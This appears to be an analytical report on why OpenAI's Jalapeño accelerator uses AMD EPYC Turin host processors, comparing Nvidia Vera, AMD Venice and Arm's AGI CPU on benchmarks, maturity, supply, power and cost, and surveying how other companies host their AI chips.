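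In 2026, AI data centres have made both server processors and memory scarce. Agents are one cause, because their tools run on CPUs. According to Itdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*, AMD says that AI data centres used to have one CPU for every four GPUs, now have about one for each, and are still adding CPUs faster than GPUs. AMD has a commercial interest in this claim, and its count includes CPUs that don't host accelerators. Jalapeño still has the old ratio of one to four, so its hosts expose OpenAI to the shortage less than a system with more CPUs per accelerator might.

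List prices for the processors have risen less than talk of a shortage would suggest. The top Venice costs $14,904, only $91 more than the top Turin did in 2024, and about a quarter less per core. The price of the cheapest model rose more, from $527 to $700, according to TechSpot's *AMD's new Epyc Venice lineup starts at $700* (2026), which listed the prices before AMD had finalized them. But list prices don't show how long buyers have to wait or which discounts have disappeared.

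Choosing Turin may ease supply slightly, because OpenAI's hosts and accelerators would not compete for the same factory lines if the hosts use Turin's faster models. TSMC makes those models, including the 9575F, on its 4-nanometre lines, while Jalapeño needs 3-nanometre capacity and Venice needs 2-nanometre. The densest Turin models, such as the 192-core 9965, however, use a 3-nanometre process.

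Memory prices are probably a larger cost risk than processor prices. In November, a ServerNews headline about Venice still referred to a DRAM shortage. If each module is 64 GB, a rack pair has 384 modules, so every $100 increase in the price of a module adds $38,400 to the cost of the rack pair, or $300 per Jalapeño chip. A 10% rise in the price of the 9575F would add almost exactly the same amount. Memory prices can rise by far more than 10% in a shortage, and 3 TB of memory per host would double the effect.

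Intel's processors would have left OpenAI just as exposed, since they use the same kind of memory. Venice could increase that exposure slightly. Its SP7 models have 16 memory channels, so a tray with two of them needs 32 modules instead of 24 to run at full speed. With 64 GB modules, OpenAI would be buying 2 TB per tray, a third more than it has so far chosen to install.

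## Was Nvidia's Vera less mature?

Vera was less mature than Turin by most measures when Richard Ho compared them. Companies had been running Turin for almost two years, while Nvidia had delivered its first standalone Veras less than five months earlier. Vera's software support was better than its age would suggest, and its individual cores are probably slightly faster than those of the fastest Turin. But benchmarks can't show how reliable a processor is in a large data centre. Jalapeño also can't use Vera's main advantage as a host, a very fast link to Nvidia's GPUs.

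### What Vera is

Vera has 88 Olympus cores, which Nvidia designed itself and which use the Arm instruction set. Nvidia's previous server processor, Grace, had 72 cores designed by Arm. Each Olympus core can run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once, so Vera can run 176. Turin's cores can also run two threads each, but Nvidia says Vera isolates the threads better, so they slow each other down less.

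All 88 of Vera's cores are on one piece of silicon, while Turin spreads its cores over several small chips in one package, so data takes longer to travel between distant cores in Turin. ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* argues that this rarely matters for programs that use one to four cores, because they fit inside one of the groups into which Turin's cores are divided.

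Vera's memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM common in phones and laptops. Each processor can have up to 1.5 TB and read it at up to 1.2 TB/s, about twice Turin's speed. The memory comes in small detachable modules, which Nvidia says are new to data centres. Two Veras could match the 1.5 TB in a Jalapeño host tray, but they can take at most 3 TB, compared with 12 TB for two Turins.

Nvidia rates Vera at 450 watts and its memory at less than 30 watts. In *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*, a review for the Linux hardware site Phoronix, Larabel (2026) puts the memory at about 50 watts or less. Two Veras with their memory would use 960 to 1,000 watts. Two 64-core Turin 9575Fs with their memory would use about 1,050 watts, if their 24 memory modules use 250 watts in total. Across 16 host trays, Vera would save at most 1.4 kW, less than 1% of a rack pair's power. If OpenAI bought 500-watt Turins, Vera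 would save up to 4.6 kW, or almost 3%.

### A fast link that Jalapeño can't use

Vera connects to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink-C2C, the company's own link between chips. Tom's Hardware gives its speed as up to 1.8 TB/s, seven times that of PCIe 6.0. These figures combine traffic in both directions, so Vera can send about 900 GB/s while receiving the same amount. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each Vera serves two GPUs. If they share the link equally, each GPU gets about 450 GB/s in each direction, while a Jalapeño chip gets about 63 GB/s from its host.

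The link is also coherent, which means that the hardware keeps track of the latest copy of any piece of data. A GPU can therefore read host memory directly, without waiting for software to copy the data. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026) explains that Nvidia designed Grace this way so that GPUs could use its memory as extra room for the KV cache. Fetching the 4.8 GB cache of a 100,000-token GLM-5.3 conversation would take about 11 milliseconds over half of Vera's link, compared with 77 milliseconds over one of Jalapeño's PCIe links.

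It would still take 77 milliseconds if Jalapeño had a Vera host. NVLink-C2C works only if both chips have the circuits for it, and Jalapeño doesn't have them. Vera's PCIe 6.0 ports wouldn't help either, because Jalapeño's link to its host is PCIe 5.0. OpenAI would have needed Nvidia's permission to build NVLink-C2C into Jalapeño before finishing the design in November 2025, and building it in would have made Jalapeño harder to use with anyone else's processors.

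Vera can still host accelerators over ordinary PCIe, as it does for eight Rubin GPUs in Nvidia's HGX Rubin NVL8 system. A Jalapeño tray also has eight accelerators. But without the fast link, Vera competes with Turin as an ordinary PCIe host, and its extra memory bandwidth helps little because Turin's memory is already faster than the links to the accelerators.

### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
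| Mid-2024 | OpenAI hires the first members of its chip team |
| 10 October 2024 | AMD launches Turin |
| March 2025 | Nvidia adds support for Vera's cores to a widely used compiler |
| November 2025 | OpenAI finishes the Jalapeño design |
| Early 2026 or about May 2026 | Jalapeño samples start running software (accounts differ) |
| March 2026 | Nvidia says that Vera is in full production |
| May 2026 | Nvidia hands over the first standalone Veras, including one delivery to OpenAI |
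| July 2026 | Nvidia publishes benchmark estimates from a pre-production Vera system |
| Second half of 2026 | Server makers are due to start selling Vera systems |
| August to October 2026 | Vera Rubin racks bring in $20 billion |
| 2 October 2026 | Tom's Hardware publishes Ho's remark |

Vera was in "full production" in March, which normally means that the factory has started making a chip in quantity, months before customers can buy finished systems. Nvidia's partners expected their systems in the second half of the year. In late May, Larabel still described Vera as "not officially out there yet".

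Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for hyperscale and high-performance computing, delivered the first standalone Veras to customers in person. TweakTown's *NVIDIA hand-delivers the first Vera CPU systems* lists the recipients as Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle. Mujtaba writes in *NVIDIA Hand-Delivers First Vera CPUs to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Oracle* that this was the first time Vera had left Nvidia's labs. Mujtaba also writes that each company received a rack, but a single server seems more likely for a delivery by hand, because a full Vera rack has 256 liquid-cooled processors.

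Large shipments began a few months later, inside Nvidia's own GPU racks. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported the platform's first big quarter, which ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $4 million to $8 million per rack, $20 billion would buy 2,500 to 5,000 racks. Each rack has 36 Veras, so Nvidia may have shipped 90,000 to 180,000 of them in three months. Vera was therefore no longer rare by the end of October. But most of that quarter's racks can have been running for weeks at most when Ho spoke, and his comment was about the standalone version.

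### Did OpenAI have to choose before it could buy Vera?

The dates suggest that OpenAI had to choose a host before it could buy standalone Veras in volume, but OpenAI has not said when it chose Turin.

OpenAI needed working hosts to test the first Jalapeño samples. Accounts differ on whether testing began in early 2026 or around May. In early 2026, no Vera had left Nvidia's labs. Even in May, the engineers would have had one unfamiliar Vera machine, with no more available until later in the year.

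Designing a new server board, having it made and fixing the first version usually takes most of a year. Shan and colleagues described the custom host tray, with its two Turins, on 25 August 2026, so work on it probably started in late 2025. Nvidia presented the details of its standalone Vera systems in March 2026.

This argument has weaknesses. Processor makers often give large customers prototypes and confidential specifications long before a launch. OpenAI, one of Nvidia's most important customers, could have used these to design a Vera tray, although this would have had the same drawback as using early samples of Venice.

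The other weakness is that OpenAI did not have to keep its first host. It could have tested its samples with Turin and planned to switch to Vera for the larger deployment expected in 2027, so the dates explain the first hosts better than the later ones. Ho also seems to have given a different reason. Roach quotes Ho as saying that Vera "is" a little bit behind, and the present tense suggests that Ho still saw a gap in autumn 2026, when OpenAI had owned a Vera for about four months.

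### What maturity could mean

Vera was less mature than Turin in four ways, though the gap was wider in some than in others. Factories had made it for less time, less software worked on it, buyers had fewer boards and suppliers to choose from, and large operators had less experience running it.

**Production.** Turin launched in October 2024, about 19 months before the first Vera deliveries in May 2026. Glitchwire's *Nvidia's Vera CPU marks a structural shift* reports that Turin brought in more than half of server processor revenue by the end of 2025. This almost certainly refers to AMD's revenue, not the whole market's, but it still shows that AMD was making Turin in large numbers around the time OpenAI finished Jalapeño.

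Age is also the easiest of Vera's disadvantages to overcome, because it only takes time. In June 2027, Vera will be as old, counted from the May deliveries, as Turin was when OpenAI finished the Jalapeño design. Most Jalapeño chips will still not have been made by then, so OpenAI could consider Vera old enough for later racks if it considered Turin old enough in late 2025.

Vera's software support was much closer to Turin's. Larabel found that the standard Linux kernel included the most important drivers from version 7.1. Vera also follows Arm's rules for server hardware, so it can use many of the same drivers as other Arm servers. Nvidia added compiler support for Vera's Olympus core more than a year before the first deliveries, earlier relative to launch than AMD did for Turin's successor, Venice.

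In May, Nvidia was still getting power management code into the standard kernel, and work on Arm's system for protecting virtual machines was continuing. Larabel's test machine ran an older kernel, 6.18, with Nvidia's patches. Tom's Hardware called it a mainline kernel, meaning the standard version without such patches, which makes the support sound more finished than it was. Large operators often prefer older kernels with long-term support, so they would probably have needed patches as well.

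OpenAI would also have had to move its own host software to Arm, including the driver for Jalapeño. Rebuilding a program is often easy, but some faults appear only afterwards. For example, one core might write a block of data and then set a flag to show that the data is ready. On an x86 processor, other cores see the two writes in that order. On an Arm processor, they may see the flag first unless the program explicitly enforces the order. A program that doesn't do this can run correctly for years on x86 and then occasionally read old data on Arm. On a Jalapeño host, the result could look like a fault in the new accelerator.

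However, OpenAI already ran models on Nvidia's Blackwell racks, which have Arm-based Grace hosts. Moving to Arm would have added work and risk to a short project, but OpenAI had people who knew how to do it.

**Boards and suppliers.** Turin had a large lead over Vera, since it comes in 27 models and works in boards adapted from the previous EPYC generation. Nvidia's Buck told Tom's Hardware in March, "We only are going to build one Vera CPU", according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles. Two Veras would give each Jalapeño chip 22 cores, which is plenty, but OpenAI couldn't save money and power by choosing a smaller model.

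Nvidia has signed up most of the big server makers, including Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, and promises systems with one or two processors and with air or liquid cooling. The number of suppliers should not be a problem for long. In early October, though, these companies had at most a few months of experience selling Vera systems, and the memory modules were new too. OpenAI needed a custom tray in any case, so the important question was how much the tray's manufacturer could reuse from earlier boards.

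Vera's biggest disadvantage was probably its shorter record in **large fleets**, because rare faults show up only after many machines have run for a long time. If a fault affects one processor in a thousand each year, a company that tests 100 processors for four months has about a 3% chance of seeing it. An operator that has run 10,000 for two years will have seen it about 20 times and will probably know the cause.

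OpenAI would see such a fault about once every two years across the 512 host processors in 16 rack pairs. A single fault that rare would hardly matter, but a new processor can have many rare faults, as well as more common ones.

Nvidia has some relevant experience from Grace, which has been in large GPU racks for years. Vera uses a newer version of Grace's on-chip network. Using Vera in Vera Rubin racks will also expose flaws in the chip, its firmware and its Linux support. It will be a weaker test of how Vera works on other companies' boards, or with PCIe accelerators that Nvidia didn't make. That may be why Ho spoke specifically of standalone Vera.

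Overall, "a little bit behind" is a fair description of Vera's software, but it understates Turin's lead in large fleets.

### Vera is fast, but Nvidia supplied the evidence

Larabel ran the first public tests at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara and published the results on 26 May 2026. Nvidia provided a machine with one Vera and limited the tests to the kinds of work it had designed the processor for. The programs, including compilers, databases, Python, file compression and video encoding, were ones Larabel already used on other servers. They were still a "small subset" of Larabel's usual tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*, and there were no power measurements.

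Vera was 10% faster than the Turin 9575F on average, as measured by the geometric mean, which is found by multiplying the results of *n* tests and taking the *n*th root. A few big wins can raise this average. For example, nine ties and one test in which Vera was 2.6 times as fast would also give it a 10% lead. Tom's Hardware reported that Vera didn't come first in most of the tests and owed its overall lead partly to very strong results in three of them: a mathematical test in the Lua language, the ClickHouse database and a collection of Java programs.

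Vera also had 88 cores in these tests, while the 9575F had 64. Per core, the 9575F compiled gem5, a large program, faster, and Vera compiled the Linux kernel faster. In its account of the review, Nvidia gave more prominence to Vera's 1.5-fold lead over a 128-core x86 processor. That comparison is less useful for judging a host processor, because processors with very many cores run each core more slowly.

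In July, Nvidia published estimated scores for SPEC CPU 2026, an industry benchmark made up of ordinary programs. The throughput test runs many copies at once to keep all the cores busy. According to ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU*, two Veras scored 925 and two 128-core EPYC 9755s scored 898, a 3% lead for Vera. Nvidia tested both systems itself, and the Vera system was pre-production.

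The official scores for the 9755 are higher. Server makers submit these scores after running programs built with AMD's compiler, and some two-processor systems score more than 1,000. By that measure, Vera is at least 7% behind. Some systems with the densest Turins score more than 1,200.

Much of the difference comes from the compiler. Nvidia used GCC, a free compiler that many developers use for both x86 and Arm, and its result for the 9755 differed from the official one by about 16%. ServeTheHome considers both methods valid but treats the official results as the real scores. Nvidia's method isn't unreasonable for Jalapeño's host software, because OpenAI may well use a general compiler too.

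The choice of Turin model also matters. ServeTheHome replaced the 9755 with the 9575F, whose cores run faster. The 9575F scores about 4.8 to 5.0 points per core in the official results, and Nvidia estimates about 5.3 for Vera. Vera's per-core lead is therefore 6% to 10%, not the 1.5 times or more that some of Nvidia's charts show. Vera also has more cores, and multiplying the scores by the number of cores puts two Veras about 45% to 50% ahead of two 9575Fs in total throughput.

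Nvidia's figures for memory bandwidth have the same problem. Its white paper lists 12.7 GB/s per core for Vera and 3.1 for the 9755, so Vera has about four times as much. But the 9755 divides its bandwidth among 128 cores. At peak bandwidth, Vera has 13.6 GB/s per core and the 9575F has about 9.6, so Vera has 1.4 times as much.

AMD has published a comparison that favours Turin even more strongly than Nvidia's favours Vera. AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* claims that a 100 kW rack of 192-core Turins would do 2.37 times as much work as a rack of Veras. AMD estimated Vera's speed instead of testing one. According to its methodology description, it used Phoronix data that showed an improvement of about 1.63 times, which matches Vera's average lead over Grace in Larabel's tests. AMD therefore assumed that web servers and databases speed up by as much as the programs that Nvidia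 allowed Larabel to run.

| Comparison | Where the Vera figure came from | Who chose the tests | Result for Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux programs, against one 9575F | Nvidia's machine, at its headquarters | Larabel, within Nvidia's limits | 10% faster on average |
| SPEC throughput, against two 9755s | Nvidia's pre-production machine | Nvidia | 3% faster |
| The same, with official scores for the 9755s | Nvidia's estimate | ServeTheHome | At least 7% slower |
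| SPEC score per core, against the 9575F | Nvidia's estimate | ServeTheHome | 6% to 10% faster |
| Modelled 100 kW rack, against the 192-core 9965 | AMD's estimate, without a Vera | AMD | 58% less work per rack |

The SPEC score per core is the most useful comparison for Jalapeño, because the 9575F is the obvious candidate for its host. By the same estimate as for Venice, a 10% faster core would shorten OpenAI's fastest DeepSeek R1 response by only about 0.1%.

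None of these results contradicts Ho, because a processor can be faster than its rival and still be less ready for OpenAI's deployment. Larabel's tests could run on a single machine that Nvidia had prepared, with Nvidia's engineers nearby and Nvidia's version of Linux installed. OpenAI needs thousands of hosts that start every time, work with a new accelerator and come with spare parts.

### Who is buying Vera

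Several large companies have been less cautious than Ho. Meta has agreed to deploy several generations of Nvidia's processors in systems without GPUs, and Mujtaba lists CoreWeave, Alibaba and Oracle as other early buyers of Vera. Nvidia also says that Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested the processor and found that its memory stayed fast as more programs ran at once. But most of these companies want Vera for running agents' tools and other general work, where another server can take over if one fails, whereas a failed Jalapeño host leaves eight accelerators idle.

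Nvidia has said it doesn't intend to compete broadly with EPYC and Xeon in general-purpose servers, according to Machine Herald. It is focusing on agents. Nvidia does list servers with PCIe GPUs among the uses for standalone Vera, but it hasn't emphasized hosting other companies' accelerators.

Sales of standalone Vera are hard to judge because Nvidia's headline results give no separate figure for standalone processors. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) quotes Nvidia executive Colette Kress as saying that Vera Rubin was "off to an explosive start", but she was referring to the whole platform, and the $20 billion it earned includes GPUs.

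In March, Buck said that Huang expected standalone Vera to become "a multi-billion dollar business". Even $5 billion a year would be about 1% of Nvidia's revenue at its current rate, so losing the Jalapeño order would cost Nvidia little money. The company doesn't appear to have replied to Ho publicly.

### Does OpenAI use Vera for anything else?

OpenAI has at least tried Vera, since Buck delivered one of the first to its San Francisco headquarters. Neither company has said what OpenAI did with it or whether a larger order followed. OpenAI will also use Vera as a host in any Vera Rubin racks that run its models, because the processor is built into them. OpenAI still depends on Nvidia for training, and Nvidia has invested in it, so Ho's remark can't mean that OpenAI wants to avoid Vera altogether.

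OpenAI would most likely use standalone Vera to run code for agents and for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. When a model learns to program, ordinary processors compile and test each attempt. Wong and Patel describe the scale of this work at Microsoft's "Fairwater" data centres for OpenAI, where a 48-megawatt building of processors and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster. They also report that leading AI labs are short of processors for reinforcement learning and are competing with cloud companies for x86 servers.

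Nvidia designed Vera for these jobs and claims it runs sandboxes up to 1.5 times as fast as x86 processors. An operator can also introduce a new processor for these jobs gradually. If a few Vera servers fail, the remaining x86 servers can take over their work, and engineers don't have to determine whether an experimental accelerator caused the problem.

OpenAI seems willing to use Arm processors for such work. Glitchwire names OpenAI as a launch partner for the AGI CPU, a 136-core server processor that Arm announced the same month Nvidia presented Vera. If OpenAI uses either processor in large sandbox fleets, it will collect the failure records and software experience that Vera lacked when OpenAI needed a host for Jalapeño.

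## What hosts do other companies use with their own AI chips?

Amazon uses its own Arm processor to host its Trainium3 chip, while Google bought x86 processors to host its TPUv7, even though it also designs an Arm processor. OpenAI's use of Turin is closer to Google's choice. OpenAI may also have considered an Arm host. In October 2025, news reports linked Arm to a CPU for the chip that became Jalapeño, and OpenAI has since become a customer for Arm's first server processor.

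### The hosts compared

Most of the details come from a list that Wong and Patel published in February 2026. It covers Google, Amazon and the two vendors that sell complete racks, Nvidia and AMD. The MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) entry is based on an announcement by Arm (2026), which designed a server processor with Meta. The last column gives the number of CPUs and accelerators in one host machine or, for Rubin, in one module.

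| Accelerator | Host CPU | Instruction set | Bought or in-house | CPUs and accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Jalapeño | AMD EPYC Turin | x86 | Bought | 2 and 8 |
| Google TPUv7 | | x86 | Bought | 2 and 8 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Graviton5 | Arm | In-house | 1 and 4 |
| Microsoft Maia | | | | |
| Meta MTIA | Arm AGI CPU (planned) | Arm | Bought, co-developed with Arm | |
| Nvidia Rubin | Vera | Arm | In-house | 1 and 2 |
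| AMD MI455X | EPYC Venice | x86 | In-house | 1 and 4 |

Jalapeño's ratio of one CPU to four accelerators is the most common in the table. Only Nvidia provides more CPUs per accelerator, with one for every two GPUs. The ratio is a poor guide to computing power, though, because the processors have very different core counts. Each Rubin GPU gets 44 of Vera's cores. Each Jalapeño chip gets 16 cores if OpenAI chose the 64-core Turin 9575F, and an MI455X could get up to 64 from the largest Venice processor.

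Google's entry is the closest match to Jalapeño. Wong and Patel don't name the x86 processor, but Google must have bought it, since its own server processor, Axion, is an Arm design. Google, on its seventh generation of AI chips, therefore chose to buy an x86 host, as OpenAI did for its first. The list is ten months old, so Google may use a different host for newer TPUs.

Microsoft's row is blank because the list doesn't include Maia. Microsoft has an Arm server processor, Cobalt, but Google's example shows why that isn't enough to conclude that Cobalt hosts Maia.

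The entry for MTIA describes a plan. Arm announced the AGI CPU in March 2026 and said it would work alongside MTIA and make "orchestration" more efficient. That could mean hosting the accelerators directly or coordinating them from separate servers. Arm doesn't expect its first commercial deliveries until early 2027, so Meta must be using something else in the MTIA systems it already runs at scale.

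Nvidia and AMD both use their own CPUs in the racks they sell. Nvidia designed its Grace and Vera CPUs around a fast link to its GPUs, while AMD already had a large server processor business and could combine existing product lines. Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helios rack-scale AI hardware platform at OCP Global Summit 2025* describes a rack with AMD's accelerators, EPYC processors and network hardware, meant to compete with Nvidia's complete racks. Customers who buy either company's rack get that company's CPU. OpenAI could choose Jalapeño's host separately only because it designed its own system.

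### Why design a host?

The first reason is cost. A company that designs its own CPU pays for the design once and then avoids the chip vendor's profit on every processor. The number of CPUs it needs to break even is:

break-even number = cost of the design / saving per CPU

Suppose the design costs $500 million, including engineers, software and test chips, and each CPU then costs $2,000 less than one from AMD. Under these assumptions, the company would break even after 250,000 CPUs, enough to host a million Jalapeño chips. At 1.26 kW per chip, including hosts and switches, those systems would draw about 1.3 GW.

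OpenAI's plans go well beyond that. When it presented its partnership with Broadcom, OpenAI (2025) announced 10 GW of its own accelerators, with deployment due to finish by the end of 2029. The savings could in principle cover the cost of designing a CPU several times over. But OpenAI would have to spend the money years before it saw those savings, and the first systems would be far too few to cover the design cost.

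Amazon, Google and Microsoft can spread the cost much more widely, because they also use their CPUs in ordinary cloud servers. Amazon engineer James Hamilton says in Arm's collection of partner statements that Graviton powered most of the computing capacity Amazon's cloud business added in 2025. Amazon would need Graviton even if it had never made an AI chip, so it doesn't have to design a processor just to host Trainium, though it does have to do some extra work, such as designing a tray and writing drivers.

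These cloud processors have made Arm common in large data centres. Arm-based chips accounted for 15% of the server market at the biggest cloud companies in 2024 and more than 50% in 2025, according to Arm figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026). Arm expects more than 60% by the end of 2026. The rise is so steep that the figures probably cover only new servers. They also include Nvidia's systems, so some of the growth comes from hosts that customers got with their GPUs.

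Wong and Patel explain that hosts need fast individual cores, large caches, and high bandwidth to memory and attached devices, so that the accelerators rarely have to wait. Cloud processors have many smaller, efficient cores, and usually less cache and fewer connections, so a cloud processor isn't automatically a good host. Wong and Patel count Graviton among the successful cloud designs, so Amazon may have accepted a less specialised host in return for lower cost and tighter control. Google may have judged this trade-off differently for TPUv7, or it may have had simpler reasons, such as software that already ran on x86.

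The second reason to design a host processor in-house is to save power by leaving out features the hosts don't need. The AGI CPU gives a rough idea of how much an Arm processor could save. Each is rated at 300 watts, so two would use 600 watts, compared with 800 for two Turin 9575Fs and 1,000 for two of the largest Turins. Over a host rack with 16 trays, that would save 3.2 to 6.4 kW, or 2% to 4% of the power of a Jalapeño rack pair. These figures are based on power ratings, not measurements for the same work. Arm also claims more than twice the performance per rack of x86 processors, but bases this on estimates.

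A company that designs both the host processor and the accelerator can also choose how to connect them, as Nvidia did with NVLink-C2C. A faster link would have helped OpenAI mainly by speeding up the retrieval of idle conversations from host memory, because the gigakernel already keeps most of the work for each token on the accelerator.

An in-house CPU could also make supply more secure. In February, Wong and Patel reported that Intel had unexpectedly run down its stock of server processors and was looking to raise prices. But a company with its own design still has to reserve factory capacity. TSMC makes the AGI CPU with a 3-nanometre process. Unlike the faster Turin models, a similar CPU designed by OpenAI could compete with Jalapeño for capacity.

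### Buying a host, or part of one

A company that buys its host processor gets one that another company has designed and tested, and continues to support, so it can put all its own chip engineers on the accelerator. If the accelerator is late or sells poorly, the company hasn't also spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing a CPU.

Several smaller chip companies pair their accelerators with Arm's AGI CPU. At an industry conference in October, Arm (2026) presented such systems from FuriosaAI and Rebellions. In FuriosaAI's system, the accelerators handle prefill and decode. The CPU runs the agents' tools and supporting services, and its memory provides extra room for the models' context. One machine thus runs both the models and the agents' tools, which a large operator like OpenAI can put on separate servers. A single machine is easier for a small company to deliver to customers and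 support.

Companies can also choose an option between buying a finished CPU and designing one from scratch. Arm licenses individual core designs, leaving the customer to design the rest of the processor. It also sells compute subsystems, in which it has already combined the cores with the circuits that connect them. Microsoft used one for Cobalt, so even an "in-house" processor can contain a lot of bought design work. Since March, Arm has also offered finished chips.

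Meta's arrangement is another compromise. Meta helped develop the AGI CPU and can influence later generations, but Arm sells the processor to other companies too. This spreads the cost over more buyers but gives Meta less control, because Arm also has to consider what those buyers need.

### Which conditions did OpenAI meet?

OpenAI planned enough volume to justify its own host processor, but it had neither the time to develop one nor an existing CPU to build on. Its new chip team had only about 16 months for Jalapeño, and a server processor is a very large project that requires fast cores, memory controllers, PCIe connections, security features and reliable support for a standard operating system. A delay to the CPU would also have delayed every accelerator that depended on it.

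OpenAI could have shortened the work by licensing a compute subsystem, but it would still have needed a team to turn the subsystem into a finished chip. It would also have been testing two new processors at once.

Software would have been less of an obstacle, since OpenAI doesn't have to support outside customers' servers. That should still be true for later generations, when OpenAI will also have a larger chip team and more systems over which to spread the cost. The case for an in-house host was weak for the first generation but should therefore get stronger. However, Google's choice for TPUv7 suggests that the case may not be decisive even for an experienced company.

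### The reported Arm CPU for OpenAI

On 13 October 2025, the day OpenAI announced its partnership with Broadcom, The Information published a story by Qianer Liu and Anissa Gardizy headlined "OpenAI Is Working With SoftBank's Arm on AI Chip Effort". SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owns nearly 90% of Arm and has invested heavily in OpenAI.

Other publications repeated the story with different degrees of certainty. Tom's Hardware's *Arm developing custom CPU for OpenAI's in-house accelerator* described the server processor for the Broadcom-built chip as already in development. Citing anonymous sources close to Arm, Sun (2025) reported on the business site TMTPost that the two companies were "in discussions" about using an Arm-designed CPU.

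The accounts also differ slightly on whether OpenAI could use the CPU with Nvidia's and AMD's systems too. Tom's Hardware wrote that it could, while Sun wrote that Arm hoped it would. Sun's wording is safer because Arm stood to gain from the deal. Arm's revenue from OpenAI could have reached billions of dollars, according to the sources in the Tom's Hardware article. None of this shows that OpenAI had committed to an Arm host for its first chip.

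The timing also makes an Arm host unlikely for the first Jalapeño systems. OpenAI finished the chip's design in November 2025, about a month after the story appeared, and would soon need hosts for testing. Arm did not announce its AGI CPU until March 2026. It said then that early systems were available, but it had not begun commercial deliveries by November.

### What OpenAI is buying from Arm

Arm named OpenAI as a customer for the AGI CPU in March, along with companies including Cerebras, Cloudflare and SAP. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of industrial compute, said in a statement on Arm's website that the processor would play an important role by "strengthening the orchestration layer that coordinates large scale AI workloads".

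Katti's statement doesn't mention Jalapeño. An orchestration layer might include the hosts, but it could equally mean servers that assign requests to accelerators or keep track of agents. Arm's announcement lists "accelerator management" among the uses for the AGI CPU, but the list covers all the named customers together, so it doesn't show which of them will use the chip as a host.

Other evidence points more towards agents. OpenAI, Meta and Fujitsu supported Arm in developing a method for testing CPUs on agents' work. Arm says the method first measures the CPU separately from model inference, then checks whether a faster CPU improves the completed task. This is useful for choosing a server to run agents' tools, but of little use for judging how well a CPU would manage eight Jalapeño chips.

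The racks shown in October fit the same use. Supermicro presented one design with 128 AGI CPUs and a wider one with up to 336, compared with 32 processors in a Jalapeño host rack. Neither is the kind of host design OpenAI uses, although a manufacturer could put the AGI CPU in a tray with connections for accelerators.

Arm's delivery date may have slipped a little. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028* that Arm was preparing to ship the processor by the end of 2026. In November, 凤凰网 reported that Arm expected the first commercial deliveries between January and March 2027, the fourth quarter of its 2027 financial year. Arm could be using "shipments" and "commercial deliveries" for different events, so the two dates don't prove a delay.

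Some machines are already running. In *From deployment to open standards*, Arm vice president Eddie Ramirez mentions a deployment at the cloud company Verda, presumably of early systems from before the main deliveries.

Arm says that demand has grown since March and that it has orders extending into 2027. It expects up to $2 billion in AGI CPU revenue from all customers over its 2027 and 2028 financial years. The October 2025 story suggested that OpenAI alone could eventually bring in billions. If it does, most of its orders will probably come after those two years.

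Neither company has publicly connected the AGI CPU to the processor in the October story. The two processors could be the same product, which Arm decided to sell more widely. Alternatively, Arm could have a separate design for OpenAI, or the talks about a Jalapeño host could have ended without a deal. The first explanation seems the simplest, since Arm had only just started making its own chips and would have had little reason to begin with two similar server processors.

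### Hosts for later generations

OpenAI told Axios in August that it had begun planning the second and third generations of the chip, but neither the article nor Sina's summary of Ho's October interview mentions a host for either generation. The Information's story could still prove right for a later generation, because accounts of it don't specify which version of OpenAI's Broadcom-built accelerator it covers.

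A processor's age is a rough guide to whether OpenAI might use it with its second chip. Counting from first deliveries or general sale, Vera will be as old in June 2027 as Turin was when OpenAI finished the Jalapeño design. Venice will reach that age in December 2027 and the AGI CPU between February and April 2028. If OpenAI is as cautious with its second chip as with its first, the AGI CPU will probably be too new, unless the second chip takes much longer than Jalapeño did.

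Age matters less for Venice than for the other two, because it runs the same x86 software as Turin and OpenAI plans to use it in Helios racks anyway. An EPYC processor is therefore the most likely host for the second generation. An Arm processor is more plausible for the third, because by then OpenAI should have run the AGI CPU in other servers long enough to know how often it fails.

The hosts have their own trays, so OpenAI could also try Arm hosts sooner, with a few racks of existing Jalapeño chips whose faults it would already understand.

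## How far has deployment got, and what does AMD gain?

Jalapeño's deployment was still at an early stage in autumn 2026, and OpenAI will not get most of the chips until late 2027. OpenAI is in talks to put about 300 MW of them in a Texas data centre. That would require roughly 43,000 to 60,000 Turin processors. If those are 64-core 9575Fs at list price, AMD would earn $500 million to $700 million in revenue, less than a tenth of its data-centre business's quarterly revenue.

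### What "deployed" meant in October

Jalapeño chips can't have been deployed in large numbers by 2 October, when Roach wrote that they "are deployed" alongside Turin. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI still planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. It was still qualifying the system for production (checking that it works reliably enough to build in quantity) and preparing to run it at scale. Shan and colleagues wrote at the same time that OpenAI had only engineering samples. Jalapeño had not yet generated its first "production token", presumably the first piece of text it generates for a real user.

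OpenAI may have started early and begun using a few racks in September, or Richard Ho may have been describing test systems. Sina's statement that OpenAI had deployed the chips "internally" fits both. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI is also collecting reliability data with data-centre partners until January, so some racks may already have been in partners' buildings. Either way, the headline is poor evidence of how many hosts OpenAI has, though it is good evidence of which host it uses.

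OpenAI's June announcement sounded more ambitious, with Broadcom's Hock Tan describing "gigawatt scale data centers with Microsoft and other partners beginning in 2026". In the same announcement, OpenAI promised only an initial deployment by the end of 2026, so Tan must have been referring to the data centers' eventual size. One gigawatt of rack pairs would hold more than 700,000 Jalapeño chips, which OpenAI could not have had in a year when it was testing samples.

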